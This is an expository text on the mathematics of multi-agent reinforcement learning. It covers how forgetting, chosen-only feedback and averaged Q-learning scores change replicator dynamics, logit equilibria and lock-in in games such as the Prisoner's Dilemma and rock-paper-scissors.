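For a single learner with fixed payoffs, the resting point maximises Σ x_i f_i − (λ/β) Σ x_i ln x_i. This is the same trade-off with entropy as before, but with payoffs in place of scores. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011) point out in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* that the negative of this quantity has the form of free energy in physics, and that the learner moves to minimise it.

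In a game, each player's payoffs depend on the other's choices, so the players' choice probabilities stop changing only when each player's probabilities are the Boltzmann response to the payoffs that the other's create. This resting point is a logit equilibrium, a form of the quantal response equilibrium that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Garrido-Merchán notes that many multi-agent programs have this resting point because their agents use softmax choice and never lower the temperature.

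A logit equilibrium is usually not a Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with β = λ = 1, both players end up cooperating with probability 0.23, although cooperation is dominated and would die out without forgetting. Each earns 1.63 on average, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium, because each gains more from the other's mistakes than it loses from its own.

A Nash equilibrium that uses every action is a resting point for a forgetful learner only if it mixes the actions evenly, as Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) prove in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*. This is because all actions earn the same at such an equilibrium, and a forgetful learner responds to equal payoffs by choosing evenly. The equilibrium in Matching Pennies is an even mix, so it is a resting point at any forgetting rate.

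### Acting many times between updates

The derivation above credits every action in every round. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, reached the same equation for agents that know nothing about the game and learn only from the rewards they receive. They separated two time scales by having agents play many rounds with fixed choice probabilities before each update. Over a long enough batch, an agent takes every action many times, so it can average the rewards from each one. In a batch of 1,000 rounds with x_1 = 0.2, an agent takes action 1 about 200 times and collects a total reward of about 600 from it, an average of 3 per play.

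Sato and colleagues start from a round-by-round rule that credits only the chosen action, then take a limit that replaces the credits with each action's average reward per play. Without this averaging, an action's credits would also depend on how often the agent took it, and the learner would follow a different equation. They consider slow adaptation a reasonable assumption for learning a movement through repeated exercise or a custom through social contact, but not for rapid adaptation in real time.

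*A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems* (Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts, 2003) gives a parallel derivation for Q-learning. Its learner uses an averaged score, so dS_i/dt = λ(f_i − S_i). This changes the factor on the payoff term from β to λβ and leaves the forgetting term the same. The resting point becomes x_i proportional to exp(β f_i), and λ affects only the speed of learning. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) derives the equation in two ways and relates it to experience-weighted attraction, economists' model of how people learn in games.

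Researchers disagree about how to interpret the forgetting term. 't Hoen and Tuyls (2004), in *Analyzing Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Evolutionary Dynamics*, identify it with mutation, because mutation and exploration both supply variety. Galstyan (2009), in *Continuous Strategy Replicator Dynamics for Multi-Agent Learning*, finds no direct analogue for it in population biology and describes it as an entropy term added to the payoffs. Like mutation, forgetting keeps actions from disappearing, because −ln x_i grows without limit as an action becomes rare and eventually outweighs any payoff disadvantage. But forgetting cannot bring back an action that has already disappeared, as mutation can, because the term is zero when x_i is zero. More recently, Bauer, West and colleagues, in *Mutation-bias learning*, have connected multi-agent learning to replicator–mutator dynamics, which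 include mutation.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato and Crutchfield tested the equation on rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and each player has a separate payoff for ties. The game is zero-sum if the two tie payoffs add up to zero. Both players choosing each move with probability 1/3 is a Nash equilibrium whatever the tie payoffs are.

As in Matching Pennies, the total Kullback–Leibler divergence from equilibrium stays constant in a zero-sum game with perfect memory (λ = 0), much like energy in a mechanical system without friction. Physicists call such systems Hamiltonian. If ties give both players zero, play winds around the equilibrium in a regular pattern. If a tie gives one player 0.5 and the other −0.5, some starting points lead to Hamiltonian chaos, in which tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially.

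Sato and colleagues measured this growth for six starts with the same total divergence, varying the first player's initial probability of choosing rock from 0.05 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01. Play was chaotic from 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08 but regular from the other three. From 0.05, a small difference doubles roughly every 19 units of time. Despite the chaos, each player still earns the value of the game on average in the long run, according to *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, because of the replicator equation's regret guarantee.

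In the zero-sum game, Sato and colleagues found that forgetting makes play converge to the even mix from every starting point. When both players have a forgetting rate of 0.01, small deviations from the even mix halve about every 69 units of time.

When the tie payoffs do not cancel, the players may never settle. Sato and Crutchfield set the forgetting rate at 0.01 and the first player's tie payoff at 0.5. They found a limit cycle, a closed loop that attracts nearby play, when the second player's tie payoff was 0.025, and a chaotic attractor when it was −0.365. Play leaves the even mix in both games because the payoffs push it away faster than forgetting pulls it back. The formula that Sato and colleagues give for behaviour near the even mix puts the push at 0.087 and 0.022 per unit of time, and the pull at only 0.01.

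Raising just one player's forgetting rate can be enough to restore stability. Sato and colleagues set the tie payoffs to 0.5 and −0.3 and the second player's forgetting rate to 0.01, then varied the first player's rate. The even mix is stable when that rate is above 0.055. The players follow a limit cycle at 0.025, and play is chaotic at 0.0198.

### How many resting points, and which are stable

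Cycles and chaos of this kind need at least three actions. Kianercy and Galstyan proved that two forgetful learners with two actions each always converge to a resting point, and suggested that the limit cycles in an earlier report were actually slow convergence. These learners can have one, two or three resting points, depending on the exploration rate.

In the Stag Hunt, forgetting makes the better outcome harder to reach. With λ/β = 0.5, two identical learners settle on the stag only if their starting probability of hunting it is above 0.67, up from 0.6 without forgetting. They then hunt it 98 per cent of the time. Once λ/β exceeds about 0.73, the stag outcome disappears. At λ/β = 1, both learners end up hunting the hare 94 per cent of the time, even if they started out almost certain to hunt the stag.

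Earlier work looked for similar thresholds in large games with random payoffs. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the range of settings in which learning converges to a stable point shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, found a single resting point above a critical exploration rate. Below that rate, play was typically chaotic when the players' payoffs were opposed, and reached one of several resting points when they were aligned.

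Abdelraouf and colleagues (2026) examine a trade-off between stability and exact Nash equilibrium. They study learners that add a second signal to the cumulative score, such as a weighted record of recent payoffs, which might help a learner anticipate changes. The signal must die away when payoffs stop and cannot respond to them instantly. Like replicator learners, these learners stay at rest at any Nash equilibrium that uses every action. But Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that some of these equilibria are unstable, whatever signal the learner adds.

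One of their examples is a population with three strategies.

| Payoff to | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

At the even mix, every strategy earns 0. If strategy 1 becomes slightly more common than strategy 2, it also earns more, so its lead grows. With β = 1, a small lead can grow at rate ρ if

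1/ρ + g(ρ) = 1,

where 1/ρ is the contribution of the cumulative score and g(ρ) that of the added signal. The left side is infinitely large near ρ = 0 and falls to zero as ρ increases. It must therefore equal 1 at some positive ρ, and the lead grows at that rate.

A forgetful learner without the extra signal replaces 1/ρ with 1/(ρ + λ), which stays finite at ρ = 0. The condition becomes ρ = 1 − λ, so any forgetting rate above 1 makes the lead shrink. In this game the learner also stays at the exact Nash equilibrium, because that equilibrium is an even mix. Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that in any game whose payoffs vary smoothly, strong enough forgetting gives a logit equilibrium that attracts learners who start close to it.

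Forgetting also makes the learner less accurate. At a logit equilibrium with n actions, a player could gain at most (λ/β) ln n by switching to its best action. Weaker forgetting lowers this limit and brings the learner closer to Nash play, but it can make the equilibrium unstable. For the actions that pay 3 and 1, with λ/β = 1, the limit is 0.69 and the actual gain is 0.24.

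## Boltzmann learners who see only the payoff of the action they took

Suppose the learner still keeps cumulative scores and makes a Boltzmann choice, but sees only the payoff of the action it took, so it updates only that action's score. With this one change, the learner follows a different equation and can settle permanently on the worse of two actions.

### The second factor of x_i

In a round of length δ, the learner takes action i with probability x_i and adds δ f_i to its score. With probability 1 − x_i it takes something else, and the score of action i stays where it was. The expected increase is therefore δ x_i f_i, and the mean dynamics of the scores are

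dS_i/dt = x_i f_i.

For any Boltzmann learner, dx_i/dt = β x_i (dS_i/dt − Σ_j x_j dS_j/dt). Inserting the new scores gives

dx_i/dt = β x_i (x_i f_i − Σ_j x_j² f_j).

The payoff of action i is now multiplied by x_i², rather than by x_i as in the replicator equation. One factor of x_i comes from the softmax, as under full feedback. The other comes from sampling, because the learner credits an action with a payoff only when it takes that action. If an action has probability 0.01, an extra payoff for it therefore has a hundredth of the effect it has under full feedback.

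A constant added to all payoffs does not cancel here. The weights in Σ x_j² f_j add up to less than one, so the sum is not an average payoff. At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, they add up to 0.68. Adding a constant c to every payoff therefore adds β c x_i (x_i − Σ x_j²) to the growth of x_i, which favours common actions if c is positive and rare ones if it is negative. A squared probability also appeared with the log-barrier penalty, but there it multiplied the excess payoff, so the constant cancelled.

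Missing payoffs cause a different problem from noisy ones. Bravo and Mertikopoulos proved that full-feedback learners eliminate dominated actions however strong the noise in their observations, but their noise averages zero. A learner that records zero for the actions it did not take makes an error that averages −(1 − x_i) f_i for action i. More rounds do not remove this error, and relative to the payoff it is largest for the actions the learner takes least often.

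The extra factor of x_i also appears in softmax policy gradient, a standard reinforcement-learning method, which updates the scores in the direction that raises the average payoff fastest. Changing the score of a rare action hardly affects what the learner does, so the method changes score i in proportion to x_i (f_i − f̄), even when every payoff is known. The softmax then contributes a second factor of x_i. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) removes the extra factor by updating the scores directly with the payoffs, which brings back exponential weights. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software framework for reinforcement learning in games, describes this as a practical benefit.

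For the actions that pay 3 and 1, the benefit is large when the better action starts out rare. With β = 1, a learner following the expected policy gradient takes about 27 units of time to raise x_1 from 0.01 to 0.5, while a replicator learner takes 2.3. The policy-gradient learner still reaches 0.5 because it measures payoffs relative to their average, which cancels any constant added to all of them.

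Boltzmann learners who see only the payoff of the action they took can correct for this by dividing that payoff by the action's probability, x_i. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that this division cancels the factor x_i in the policy gradient. Neural replicator dynamics has no such factor to cancel, so its updates vary more from one sample to the next.

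### The worse action can win

Return to the chosen-only learner and the actions that pay 3 and 1. The score of action 1 rises at rate 3x_1 and the score of action 2 at rate x_2, so the log-odds of action 1 change at the rate β(3x_1 − x_2). Since x_2 = 1 − x_1, this is β(4x_1 − 1), which is positive above x_1 = 1/4 and negative below it. With β = 1:

| x_1 | Growth of score 1 | Growth of score 2 | Rate of change of x_1 | The same with full feedback |
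|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.0095 | 0.0198 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.032 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.234 | 0.18 |

The learner that starts at x_1 = 0.2 takes action 2 four times as often as action 1. Action 1 pays three times as much, but the learner credits it too rarely for that to compensate. The probability of action 1 falls to 0.1 after about 2.1 units of time and below 0.01 after about 5. From the same start, the full-feedback learner takes action 1 with probability 0.99 after 3 units.

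A learner at exactly 1/4 would stay there, but any deviation grows, so 1/4 is an unstable threshold. From x_1 = 0.3, the learner reaches 0.99 after about 3.8 units. Near x_1 = 1 it moves faster than the full-feedback learner, because it rarely takes the rival action and so rarely credits it.

With any number of actions and fixed positive payoffs, the learner settles on the action with the largest initial product x_i f_i. This happens because the ratio of x_i to x_j grows whenever x_i f_i exceeds x_j f_j, which widens the gap between the two products. In the example, the initial products are 0.6 and 0.8. A learner that starts with equal probabilities finds the best action, at least in the mean dynamics, but one that starts with a high enough probability on another action settles on that action instead.

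The chosen-only equation with β = 1 is also the replicator equation for a population whose members meet at random, where a member using strategy i earns f_i when meeting another user of i and nothing otherwise. The expected payoff of strategy i is then x_i f_i. So a single learner facing two fixed payoffs behaves like a population with a coordination problem, in which a strategy does well only if enough others already use it.

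### What leaving a score alone assumes

If we subtract 4 from both payoffs, so that the actions pay −1 and −3, the dynamics under full feedback don't change. Under chosen-only feedback, the log-odds change at the rate β(−x_1 + 3x_2), or β(3 − 4x_1), which is positive below x_1 = 3/4 and negative above it. From any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, the learner settles at x_1 = 3/4. It no longer converges to the worse action, but it keeps choosing that action with probability 1/4.

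Each time the learner takes an action, that action's accumulated score falls and the other action becomes more attractive, so the two scores stay close together. Taking action 1 lowers its score by one point and taking action 2 lowers its score by three, so the scores stay close only if the learner takes action 1 three times as often.

Both examples implicitly set foregone payoffs to zero. Suppose instead that after each round the learner adds the payoff it received to the score of the action it took, and adds the same guess m to the score of every other action. Subtracting m from every score does not change the choice probabilities. The action taken has then gained its payoff minus m, and the others have gained nothing. So this learner chooses each action with the same probability in every round as a learner that updates only the score of the action it took and faces payoffs that are all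 lower by m.

Leaving the scores alone is the case m = 0. The learner has not declined to judge the actions it did not take. It has judged that they would have paid nothing. (This is a fact about cumulative scores. A learner with averaged scores that does the same in effect assumes that the other actions would have paid what it already expected of them.)

The table gives the mean dynamics for several guesses when the true payoffs are 3 and 1.

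| Assumed foregone payoff m | Payoffs minus m | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 103 and 101 | The worse action wins if x_1 starts below 0.495 |
| 0 | 3 and 1 | The worse action wins if x_1 starts below 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 and −1 | The better action wins from every start |
| 4 | −1 and −3 | x_1 settles at 0.75 |
| 100 | −97 and −99 | x_1 settles at 0.505 |

If the guess is below both payoffs, either action turns out better than expected, and the learner becomes more likely to repeat whichever one it took. A guess above both has the opposite effect. The good action turns out better than expected and the bad one worse only if the guess lies between the two payoffs. When the guess m is 2, halfway between them, the log-odds of choosing the good action rise at the constant rate β, and the learner follows the replicator equation exactly, at half the usual speed.

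That would be an easy remedy if the learner knew where to set m. It might find out if payoffs are fixed, but in a game the right value can change with the opponent's behavior. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperating yields 3y and defecting yields 1 + 4y against an opponent who cooperates with probability y. For m to lie between the two payoffs, it must be between 0 and 1 against an opponent who always defects and between 3 and 5 against one who always cooperates, so no fixed m works against both.

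Adding a constant to every payoff can therefore change the outcome, even if the experimenter doesn't intend it to. In the route-choice experiment by Selten and colleagues, a driver's payoff was 40 minus the travel time in minutes. If a commuter's main road always takes 25 minutes and the side road always takes 35, the payoffs are 15 and 5. A chosen-only Boltzmann learner that starts with a probability below 1/4 of taking the main road then ends up taking the side road every day. If the payoff were simply minus the travel time, −25 and −35, the same learner would settle into taking the main road 58 per cent of the time, although the travel times and the preference for a shorter trip are the same.

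Economists face this problem when they fit learning models to laboratory data. Many of their models credit an untaken action with a fraction w of its foregone payoff, so that w = 1 is full feedback and w = 0 is chosen-only feedback. The expected credit to action i is then (x_i + w(1 − x_i)) f_i. In the example, the threshold falls from 0.25 at w = 0 to 0.125 at w = 0.2. It vanishes once w reaches the ratio of the worse payoff to the better one, which is 1/3 in this case. With payoffs of 103 and 101, that ratio is about 0.98, so even slightly discounting foregone payoffs would make the outcome depend on where the learner started.

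Xie (2019), in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, shows that adding a constant to the payoffs changes the learning path in many such models. Researchers usually enter the money that participants earned as the payoff, which makes zero dollars the line between success and failure. Xie finds this implausible in many games and estimates the participants' payoff scale from their choices instead. In repeated-game experiments, participants treated a reward of zero dollars as a failure, as if the action they passed up would have paid something. Adding a constant has no effect in models that credit taken and untaken actions equally, so Xie suggests shifting the payoffs to distinguish the two kinds of model.

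### Why a learner with positive payoffs gets stuck

Mean dynamics describe a learner that takes very small steps. In the random process itself, if every payoff is at least some fixed positive number, the learner eventually repeats one action forever.

Suppose there are two actions, rounds have length 1, and payoffs are at least 1. Let r = x_1/x_2 be the current odds of action 1. If the learner takes action 2 in each of the next n rounds, the score of action 2 rises by at least n while the score of action 1 does not change, so the odds of action 1 fall to at most r exp(−βn). Since a probability is never larger than the corresponding odds, the chance of taking action 1 in the following round is also at most r exp(−βn).

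These chances sum to at most r/(1 − exp(−β)) over all n, which is finite. The chance that the learner never tries action 1 again is at least the product of the factors 1/(1 + r exp(−βn)) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. This product is positive because the sum of the terms r exp(−βn) is finite. For the learner that starts at x_1 = 0.2, with β = 1 and an action 2 that pays 1, the product is about 0.69, which is the chance that this learner never takes action 1, the better action.

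It remains to show that the learner cannot keep switching between actions forever. At any moment, one of the two actions has a probability of at least one half, so the odds of the other are at most 1. With r = 1 and β = 1, the product is then at least 0.30, so whatever has happened so far, the learner has at least a 0.30 chance of taking the more likely action forever. If it ever takes the other action, it does so after a finite number of rounds, and the same bound then applies to whichever action is now more likely. The chance of this happening k times is at most about 0.7^k, which goes to zero as k grows, so the learner locks in with probability one. The same argument works for more actions, with a smaller bound.

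The learner can lock in on either action. An even start is well above the threshold of 1/4, and the mean dynamics lead from there to action 1. Yet with β = 1 the learner locks in on action 2 with a probability of about 31 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases it never tries action 1. If it does try action 1, the payoff of 3 usually leads it to lock in on that action. A smaller sensitivity makes lock-in on the worse action less likely. With β = 0.1, the chance that a learner with an even start never tries action 1 is about 1 in 5,300, because the early scores hardly affect its choices. But the chance of locking in on the worse action is above zero for every positive β and every start that gives that action a positive probability.

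A learner locked in on action 2 loses 2 in every round, so its total loss grows without limit, while the total loss of a full-feedback learner is bounded.

Lock-in also means that dominated actions need not be eliminated. Suppose two chosen-only learners with β = 1 play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each starts out cooperating with probability one half. If both cooperate, each earns 3 and becomes much more likely to cooperate again. The chance that both cooperate in every round is about 0.23. The chance that both defect in every round is only 0.09, because each earns 1 from mutual defection, which raises the score more slowly. In the mean dynamics, two learners who start with the same probability of cooperating end up cooperating for good if that probability is above 0.65.

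This cooperation depends on the learners never recording the payoff of 5 that defecting would have earned. They do better here than learners who know more, but only by luck. In the Harmony game, where cooperation is dominant, the same mechanism can keep both players defecting if mutual defection has a payoff above zero.

A learner can get stuck even when it reasons well. Sobel (2000), in *Economists' Models of Learning*, describes an agent who repeatedly chooses between two options of unknown quality and sees only how the chosen one performed. Even if this agent plans optimally, it eventually sticks with one option, sometimes the worse one, as long as it values future payoffs less than present ones. Trying the other option means giving up some expected payoff now, and at some point the agent no longer expects the information to make up for that loss.

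The Boltzmann learner can also lock in to one option, but it does so without planning. Adding 100 to both payoffs would not change the optimal agent's plan, since it gets the bonus whatever it does, but would make the Boltzmann learner lock in almost at once. Sobel also points out that the optimal agent's lock-in depends on the quality of the options staying fixed. If there is a small constant chance that the quality of an abandoned option changes, the agent keeps returning to it. A locked-in Boltzmann learner does not, as long as the payoff of the option it settled on stays positive. Real subjects, "both men and mice" in Sobel's phrase, tend not to settle on one option in such experiments, so neither model describes them well.

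### Rustichini's comparison of two choice rules

Lock-in depends on the exponential in Boltzmann choice as well as on the missing payoffs. *Optimal properties of stimulus response learning models* (Rustichini, 1999) studies a single decision maker under two rules for turning cumulative scores into choices. The exponential rule is Boltzmann choice. The linear rule picks each action with probability proportional to its score, so scores of 6 and 2 give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

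Under the linear rule, the learner's long-run behavior depends on which payoffs it sees. *Reinforcement Learning with Foregone Payoff Information in Normal Form Games* (Funai, 2019) reports a result by Rustichini for a learner that sees every payoff, which Rustichini calls full information. The probability of each action converges to that action's expected payoff divided by the sum of the expected payoffs of all actions. If two actions have expected payoffs of 3 and 1, their scores after n rounds are close to 3n and n when n is large, so the probability of taking the better action settles at three quarters.

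Rustichini's result is that a linear learner that sees only the payoff of the action it took converges to the best action. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, found the proof incomplete. The proof relies on a theorem about equations with a global attractor, a state that every starting point leads to. The mean dynamics here are a variant of the replicator equation, which strictly speaking has no such state, because an action with zero share stays at zero. Hopkins and Posch supplied a different argument and concluded that the result was still right, because a learner whose starting scores are all positive converges to a worse action with probability zero.

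When the learner sees the payoff of every action, the exponential rule gives the replicator equation, so the learner ends up taking the best action. When the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, the lock-in proof above shows that it can settle on a worse one. With payoffs of 3 and 1, for example, it can end up always taking the action that pays 1. Funai adds that Rustichini's results for the exponential rule differ from those for the linear rule.

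| Choice rule | Learner sees every payoff | Learner sees only the payoff of the action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Better action three quarters of the time | Better action always |
| Exponential | Better action always | One action always, possibly the worse |

Withholding the foregone payoffs helps the linear learner and harms the exponential one. The linear rule depends on the ratio of the scores, and full information keeps this ratio at 3 to 1. When only the chosen action earns credit, the better action gets credit more often as its probability grows, and the ratio can increase without limit. The learner does not get stuck on one action early, because after n rounds on one action its chance of trying the other falls only like 1/n, and these chances sum to infinity. The exponential rule depends on the difference between the scores. With full information, that difference grows in favour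 of the better action, but with chosen-only feedback it grows in favour of whichever action the learner is taking.

Funai extended the linear case from a single decision maker to games and found that seeing foregone payoffs can again leave players worse off. In one example, two players each earn 2 if they choose the same action and 1 if they choose different ones. Linear learners who see only their own payoffs learn to coordinate and earn 2 each. If they also see their foregone payoffs and give them more than about 0.65 times the weight of realised payoffs, both end up choosing each action half the time and earn 1.5 on average. For the exponential rule, *Reinforcement learning with foregone payoff information in normal form games* (Funai, 2022) gives conditions under which players who see their foregone payoffs almost surely converge to a Nash equilibrium.

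## Q-learning when only the chosen action is updated

A learner that updates only the chosen action and keeps cumulative scores locks in because the score of the action it repeats grows without limit. Q-learning also updates only the chosen action, but its scores are averages, so the score of a repeated action levels off at that action's payoff.

In general, a Q-learner keeps a separate score for each action in each situation, or state, that it can be in. A learner that plays the same game over and over and ignores past moves is always in the same state, which makes the rule simple. After taking action i and receiving a payoff r, it replaces S_i with

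S_i + α (r + γ max_j S_j − S_i)

and leaves its other scores alone. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the score moves. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets how much future payoffs count, and the learner uses its best current score as an estimate of what it can earn from the next round on. If γ is 0, this is the plain averaged score. With α = 0.1, a payoff of 3 moves it from 0 to 0.3, and a second payoff of 3 moves it to 0.57.

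### The averaged-score equation

Take γ = 0 first. In each round, the learner takes action i with probability x_i, and the score then moves by α(f_i − S_i) on average. Otherwise the score stays where it is. With time measured in rounds, the mean dynamics are

dS_i/dt = α x_i (f_i − S_i).

Each action's score moves towards that action's payoff, and it moves faster the more often the learner takes the action. With α = 0.1, the gap between score and payoff halves every 14 rounds for an action with probability 0.5, and every 690 rounds for an action with probability 0.01.

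Boltzmann choice gives every action a positive probability, so the scores stop changing only when S_i = f_i for every action. The learner's rest point is therefore the same logit equilibrium as under full feedback. With β = 1, the learner at this equilibrium again chooses the action that pays 3 over the one that pays 1 with probability 0.88.

When payoffs are fixed, the learner's scores converge to them from any start. The scores always stay within the range spanned by the payoffs and the starting scores, which limits the gap between them and keeps every action's probability above some minimum. If that range runs from 0 to 3 and β = 1, a learner with two actions takes each of them at least once in about 21 rounds on average, so it never permanently stops trying either one.

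### Starting scores matter

Inserting the averaged-score equation into the equation that holds for any Boltzmann learner gives

dx_i/dt = αβ x_i [x_i (f_i − S_i) − Σ_j x_j² (f_j − S_j)].

The substitution used under full feedback no longer removes the scores from the equation. With full feedback, the equation contained only differences between scores, which can be computed from the log-odds. Here the learner's choice probabilities weight each score differently, so the equation also depends on the general level of the scores, which cannot be computed from those probabilities.

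The next table shows four learners who all take action 1 with probability 0.2 and have β = 1. The actions pay 3 and 1. The last three columns give the expected change per round as a multiple of α.

| Score of action 1 | Score of action 2 | Change in score 1 | Change in score 2 | Change in log-odds of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.39 | −2 | 1.28 | 2.40 | −1.12 |
| −1.39 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
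| −0.39 | 1 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 2.61 | 4 | 0.08 | −2.40 | 2.48 |

If these learners updated both scores in every round, the log-odds would rise by 3.39α in all four cases. Because they update only the chosen action, the learner with the lowest scores moves away from the better action at first. Both payoffs exceed its scores, so the score of action 2, which it takes most often, rises faster. The learner with the highest scores gets less from action 2 than its score predicts, so it lowers that score and quickly turns to action 1.

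A learner that averages payoffs improves its guesses about the actions it did not take as it gains experience, while a learner that adds payoffs up always guesses zero for them. Adding a constant to every payoff without changing the starting scores therefore changes the averaging learner's path but not its final probabilities.

The learner can take a long time to switch to the better action. Suppose β = 1 and the scores of actions 1 and 2 are −4 and 1, because action 1 used to pay −4 and now pays 3. The learner tries action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁵), or about once in 150 rounds. With α = 0.1, the first try raises its score to −3.3 and halves the average wait for the next one. Action 1 becomes the more likely choice after 12 tries, which take about 330 rounds on average. A learner that saw both payoffs would need 12 rounds. With β = 2, the wait for the first try alone averages 22,000 rounds.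 Over shorter horizons, a Q-learner can look the same as a learner that has locked in.

### The factor that the older derivation left out

Tuyls and colleagues derive the replicator equation plus the forgetting term by setting dS_i/dt = α(f_i − S_i) for every action, so S_i changes even while action i is not being chosen.

An appendix of *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) gives the same derivation, and the gap is easy to spot there. It defines a player's expected payoff from an action given that the player chooses it, but then moves the action's score towards that payoff at rate α whether or not the player chooses the action. This omits the factor x_i, the probability that the player chooses action i.

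In *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022) rewrite the two-action replicator equation with its forgetting term as a sum of two parts. Each part is the sensitivity of x_1 to one score, S_i, multiplied by α(f_i − S_i). By the chain rule, α(f_i − S_i) must be the rate at which S_i changes, so the equation holds only if the learner updates both scores in every round.

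The equation is valid for learners who update every score, such as Sato and Crutchfield's agents, who play many rounds between updates. Hu and colleagues accept that use and object only to applying the equation to ordinary Q-learning.

The missing factor matters more when the choices are more uneven. If a learner takes all n actions equally often, the factor is 1/n for each, and leaving it out only makes learning look n times too fast. If there are two actions with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the first action's score adjusts 99 times as fast as the second's, and the two equations can give different directions of change.

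According to Hu and colleagues, Kaisers and Tuyls noticed in 2010 that Q-learners in two-player games can depart from the replicator model. They preferred the model's behaviour, so they changed the algorithm to match it, producing frequency-adjusted Q-learning. Leslie and Collins had already changed the algorithm in 2005 to deal with unequal update frequencies.

*A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) still states, without the qualification, that the replicator equation can be obtained from the dynamics of Q-learning agents. It uses the equation to simulate multi-agent learning after rescaling all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Rescaling is harmless under the replicator equation, but for an ordinary Q-learner whose scores start at zero, it would put every payoff at or above the starting scores, which favours whichever action the learner takes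 first. Garrido-Merchán (October 2026) does include the qualification.

### Two Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2024), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, measured how far the older equation's predictions can be from the algorithm's behavior. They simulated two Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above (3, 0, 5 and 1), β = 1 and α = 0.01. Each learner saw only its own payoff. Under the older equation, both learners should settle at a cooperation probability of 0.227 within a few hundred rounds, whatever their starting scores and discount factor.

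Goll and colleagues varied the discount factor and the general level of the starting scores, with five runs from each starting point.

| γ | Level of starting scores | What the learners did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Took a different path from the predicted one, then settled around 0.227 |
| 0 | 5 | Stayed near an even mix at first, then settled around 0.227 |
| 0.8 | 0 | Mostly oscillated; some seemed to settle on mutual cooperation |
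| 0.8 | 25 | Oscillated |

With γ = 0, the older equation predicts the wrong trajectory but the correct end point, as the averaged-score equation implies. With γ = 0.8, it gets both wrong.

In single runs with γ = 0.8, two learners who started out cooperating with probabilities 0.5 and 0.48 soon reached a state that looked stable, but began to oscillate after about 70,000 rounds. Two others, who started at 0.9 and 0.7, cooperated almost all the time for about two million rounds. They then fell into the same apparently stable state as the first pair and finally into the same oscillation.

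To explain this, Goll and colleagues kept the choice probability in the expected update:

change in S_i per round = α x_i (f_i + γ max_j S_j − S_i).

This model has four variables, two scores for each learner, and reproduces the simulated learners' behavior. The exact timing varies from run to run because a learner's early random choices affect its later ones.

### Why the discount factor matters

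When a learner has only one state, discounting does not affect its choices at rest, because the future is the same whichever action it takes. The best score M satisfies M = max f + γM, so M = max f/(1 − γ), and every score equals its payoff plus the same amount γM. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.8, that amount is about 7.6. The scores for cooperating and defecting are 8.3 and 9.5, compared with 0.7 and 1.9 when γ = 0, so the gap is 1.2 in both cases.

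Away from a rest point, the learner applies the discounted term only to the action it takes. The term then acts like the same amount added to every payoff, and that amount grows with the scores.

This explains the long spells of cooperation. Suppose both learners start with a cooperation probability of 0.9 and scores of 1.1 for cooperating and −1.1 for defecting. As they cooperate, the score for cooperating climbs towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. They defect so rarely during the climb that the score for defecting gets no higher than about −0.7. Once the score for cooperating is close to 15, the chance of defecting in a given round is about 1 in 6 million.

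Defecting against a cooperator would yield a target of 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, so the stale score is far too low. But each defection moves the score only 1 per cent of the way to the target, or 0.18, which makes the next defection 19 per cent more likely. The expected waits for successive defections, 6.4 million rounds, then 5.4 million, and so on, add up to about 40 million. Goll and colleagues say in one place that their model takes 40 million rounds to reach the rest point from this start, and in another that it takes four billion. This calculation supports the smaller figure.

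The simulated pair that started at 0.9 and 0.7 gave up cooperating much sooner, probably because the second learner defected more often in the early rounds, which kept its score for defecting less outdated. With γ = 0 and β = 1, cooperation could not last as it did in these simulations, because the score for cooperating would never exceed 3 and a learner that started at 0.9 would still defect at least about once in 60 rounds.

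An observer who watched only the choices would mistake two million rounds of cooperation for an equilibrium. Goll and colleagues recommend looking at all the scores, because a score that is still drifting may be the only sign that the state is temporary.

### Where the oscillation comes from

For β = 1, Goll and colleagues found that the rest point attracts every path when γ is below about 0.75. Above that value it becomes unstable, and learners approach a closed loop around it instead, except for pairs with exactly equal scores, which still converge to the rest point.

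A short calculation gives the same threshold. Near the rest point, a small change in the gap between a learner's two scores changes its cooperation probability by 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.175 times as much. If the two learners deviate from rest by equal and opposite amounts, one cooperates slightly less than at rest and the other slightly more.

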